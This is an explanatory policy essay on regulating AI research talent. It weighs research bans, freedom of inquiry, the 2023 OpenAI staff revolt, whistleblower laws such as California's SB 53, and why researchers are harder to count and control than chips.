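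In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes several ways a ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not let inspectors see their secret programmes. AI systems that can do research would make limits on human researchers much less useful. Scher points out that such systems are easy to copy and hard to find, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so he wants governments to prepare controls before they are sure they need them.

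The other main objection concerns freedom of inquiry. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." They cite a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. It is still unsettled whether the American constitution allows this. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

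It would also be hard to decide what to ban. FlashAttention, a faster attention method, helps medical models as well as general ones, for example. Officials who made such decisions would have great power over science. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because control of a superintelligence could end up with between one and ten people. This will persuade those who already expect someone to build one soon. For anyone else, the treaty would definitely hinder research in return for an uncertain benefit.

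### Can staff hold back their employers?

In November 2023, researchers showed how much power they can have after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned that week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

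The OpenAI staff's threat to leave was credible partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the chips they would need, so their letter, often cited as evidence for the talent view, also shows the importance of compute. The staff were trying to get their chief executive back, not to make OpenAI more cautious, and many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Scarce researchers can force a company to change course, but they may use that power to protect its growth.

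Staff have had less success asking for more openness about risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using contracts that prevent criticism and to let staff report concerns anonymously. After public criticism, OpenAI had already promised not to enforce such terms against most former employees.

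Some of these protections are now law. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so many researchers who build the models may not be protected. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Such laws help governments learn what labs are doing, but they don't give staff a vote in the labs' decisions.

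Scarcity gives staff much leverage in 2026 only if many of them act together or the few who act are very hard to replace. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab that lost a tenth of its researchers would progress about 6 per cent more slowly, and one that lost nine-tenths would progress 72 per cent more slowly. The formula assumes that all researchers are equally good, so losing a few exceptional ones could slow the lab more than it predicts. Still, a lab can usually survive the resignation of a minority worried about safety, and those who stay may be less worried.

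High pay shows that labs badly want to keep their researchers, which gives the researchers leverage. But much of that pay comes as shares, which lose value if a protest harms the company. The researchers' position may also weaken as AI agents take over more of the work.

### Why people are harder to regulate than chips

Officials can count chips, and only a few companies make the best ones, but it is much less clear which people they should count. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and say many people believe only a few hundred are critical. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The largest of these figures is more than ten thousand times the smallest, a far wider range than satellite estimates give for the number of chips at a data centre.

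Researchers also have rights. A government can seize a chip or refuse to license its sale, but it can't decently treat a person that way. Nor can it recover what a researcher has already taught others. Unlike a smuggler, who gives up each chip he sells, a researcher can teach a method to a thousand people and still know it.

Proponents of the talent view reply that chips may be easier to regulate without being more important. If a government controls only chips, its limits will weaken as researchers find more efficient methods. The Carnegie Endowment calls talent "a quantifiable input," and the number of people who matter most may also be small. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. If he is right, a government could identify nearly all of them. Barnett notes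 that a secret project would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing.

Important researchers are much harder to identify before they succeed. A list of famous names from 2023 would have missed DeepSeek's young staff. This is a serious problem for travel bans and research controls, because governments have to identify the right people in advance. It matters less for immigration, because a country that admits many able students doesn't need to know which of them will turn out to be exceptional.
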